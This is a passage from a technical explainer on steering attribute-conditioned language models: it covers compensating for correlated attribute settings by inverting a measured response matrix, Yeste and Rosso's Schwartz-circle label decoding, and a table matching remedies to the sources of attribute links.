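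To test overlap, the researchers had Llama-2-7B continue film reviews under two prompts. The first specified a very positive tone. The second specified text without threats or profanity, and the researchers deliberately added an instruction to be slightly negative. Over ten ratios of strength between the prompts, the positivity score averaged 0.556 with their method and 0.533 with fixed weights. In the reverse test, where the first prompt specified a negative tone and the second included a positive one, their method's advantage was 1.3 points.

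These gains are small and may have little to do with overlap. Perplexity also fell from 15.5 to 6.6, meaning the text became much more predictable to a language model. That would fit a method that mainly makes the model choose likelier words, which could strengthen any attribute named in the prompt. Yang and colleagues didn't report toxicity in this test, so it's unclear whether the extra positivity weakened the other request. In a separate experiment where toxicity was the main target, their method beat fixed weights on Llama-2-7B (0.159 against 0.199) but was slightly worse on two other models. The method also has to run the model once per attribute, and once with no attributes, for each word it writes.

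### Compensating with the settings

A developer who has measured the response matrix can leave the model alone and correct the user's request. If R is the matrix, the settings that should produce a desired change are

change in settings = R⁻¹ × desired change in attributes

In the noisy-label example, moving attribute 1 by one unit without moving attribute 2 requires changing the settings by +2.39 and −1.11. The software would make this adjustment in the background, so the user would see only one attribute move.

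But the model may never have been trained on such a request. Given the correlation between the labels, only about 1% of the training responses in this example have a pair as unusual as +2.39 and −1.11. The calculation assumes that the model still behaves predictably for such a pair, and experiments with rare combinations give little reason to trust that assumption.

Inverting the matrix also magnifies errors in it. Suppose the true off-diagonal entries are 0.30 but the developer measured 0.25, which could easily happen by chance with 400 prompts. The same settings would then raise attribute 2 by about 0.12, even though they were supposed to leave it unchanged.

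Compensation can look strange even when it stays within range. Take the made-up matrix for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, with all three settings at 2, and suppose a user wants one point less verbosity and no other change. Solving the equation gives:

| | Change in setting | Exact new setting | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.85 | 2.85 | 3 |
| Correctness | −0.64 | 1.36 | 1 |
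| Verbosity | −1.49 | 0.51 | 1 |

The correctness setting has to be lowered because raising the helpfulness setting also raises correctness. If the model accepts only whole numbers, the rounded settings lower verbosity by 0.6, raise helpfulness by 0.1 and lower correctness by 0.1. That side effect is smaller than the 0.2-point drop in helpfulness from lowering only the verbosity setting, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to ask a model for less correct answers.

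The matrix describes the model near the settings where the developer measured it, so after a large correction the developer needs to measure again at the new settings. The matrix also covers only the measured attributes. If the compensated settings made the model more confident, the matrix would not show it unless confidence had its own row.

If the values followed the cosine rule, compensation would be impossible. Their ten-by-ten matrix would have rank two and therefore no inverse, so no combination of settings would raise benevolence alone.

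### Using the structure that is already known

The other remedies try to weaken links, but a developer could also use a known pattern of links to improve the labels. Yeste and Rosso tried this with Schwartz's circle in their value-labelling software. Their classifier gives each value a probability and normally reports every value above a threshold. Schwartz-geometry decoding instead picks the set of values with the highest total score:

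score = evidence for each value + 0.1 × neighbouring pairs − 0.2 × opposed pairs

The evidence for a value is how far its log-odds exceed its threshold. Neighbours are values up to two steps apart, and the closest pairs count most. Opposed values are at least eight steps apart. The adjustment is small, so if the threshold is 50%, a value opposed to one already chosen needs a probability of about 55%.

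The control used the same method with the 19 values in a random order around the circle. Yeste and Rosso scored both versions with a "geometry cost", which is lower when the mistakes fall near the correct values on Schwartz's circle and not far from them:

| Method | Geometry cost | Accuracy (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds only | 0.5634 | 0.2934 |
| Random order | 0.5625 | 0.2935 |
| Order from values that co-occur in the data | 0.5628 | 0.2935 |
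| Schwartz's order | 0.5480 | 0.2943 |

Schwartz's order beat the random one by 0.0145, and the difference was statistically significant in all five training runs. But the comparison favoured Schwartz's order, because the metric measures distance on the same circle that the method uses to choose its labels. A version that discourages randomly chosen pairs is unlikely to reduce that distance. Accuracy is the more neutral test, and it hardly changed. The selection procedure allowed only a slight loss of accuracy but didn't prevent a gain, so an informative circle could have raised accuracy.

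The circle also had little opportunity to affect the results, since only 901 of the 14,569 test sentences expressed more than one value. The method changed the labels of about 2.5% of sentences. When Yeste and Rosso used the circle to train the classifier instead, by penalising probability placed far from the correct values, the random order reduced that kind of error at least as much as Schwartz's order did. Another version, which gave nearby values partial credit, cut accuracy from 0.29 to 0.17.

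In an attribute predictor like SteerLM's, the same approach could make entanglement worse. A predictor biased towards assigning neighbouring values together will label more texts with both benevolence and universalism, and one biased against assigning opposed values together will miss some texts that do combine benevolence with power. A conditioned model needs those unusual texts to learn to move its settings separately. SMORM's joint training is a safer example to follow when improving predictors, because it adds evidence about the responses rather than an assumption about the labels.

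### Matching the remedy to the link

Which remedy to try depends on whether the link is an artefact of the ratings and training data, part of what the attributes mean, or a real conflict of aims:

| Source of the link | Remedies worth trying | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| **Artefact:** the user left other settings blank | Require a full profile, or fill in sensible defaults | Control qualities that have no setting |
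| **Artefact:** some combinations are rare in training | Counterfactual pairs, reweighting | Supply combinations that no response can satisfy |
| **Artefact:** the labels are noisy | Counterfactual pairs, a better predictor, compensation | Correct errors that nobody has measured |
| **Artefact:** the reward favours length for its own sake | ODIN, a fitted length correction, counterfactual pairs | Guarantee that the bias doesn't move to another attribute |
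| **Meaning:** two attributes are nearly the same | Merge them, or rewrite their definitions | Keep the rare cases where they differ |
| **Meaning:** two attributes partly overlap | Rotated components, possibly an adjustment at decoding | Keep both the original names and full separation |
| **Conflict of aims:** more of one usually means less of the other | A constraint, or a single axis between the two | Avoid the trade-off on prompts that force a choice |
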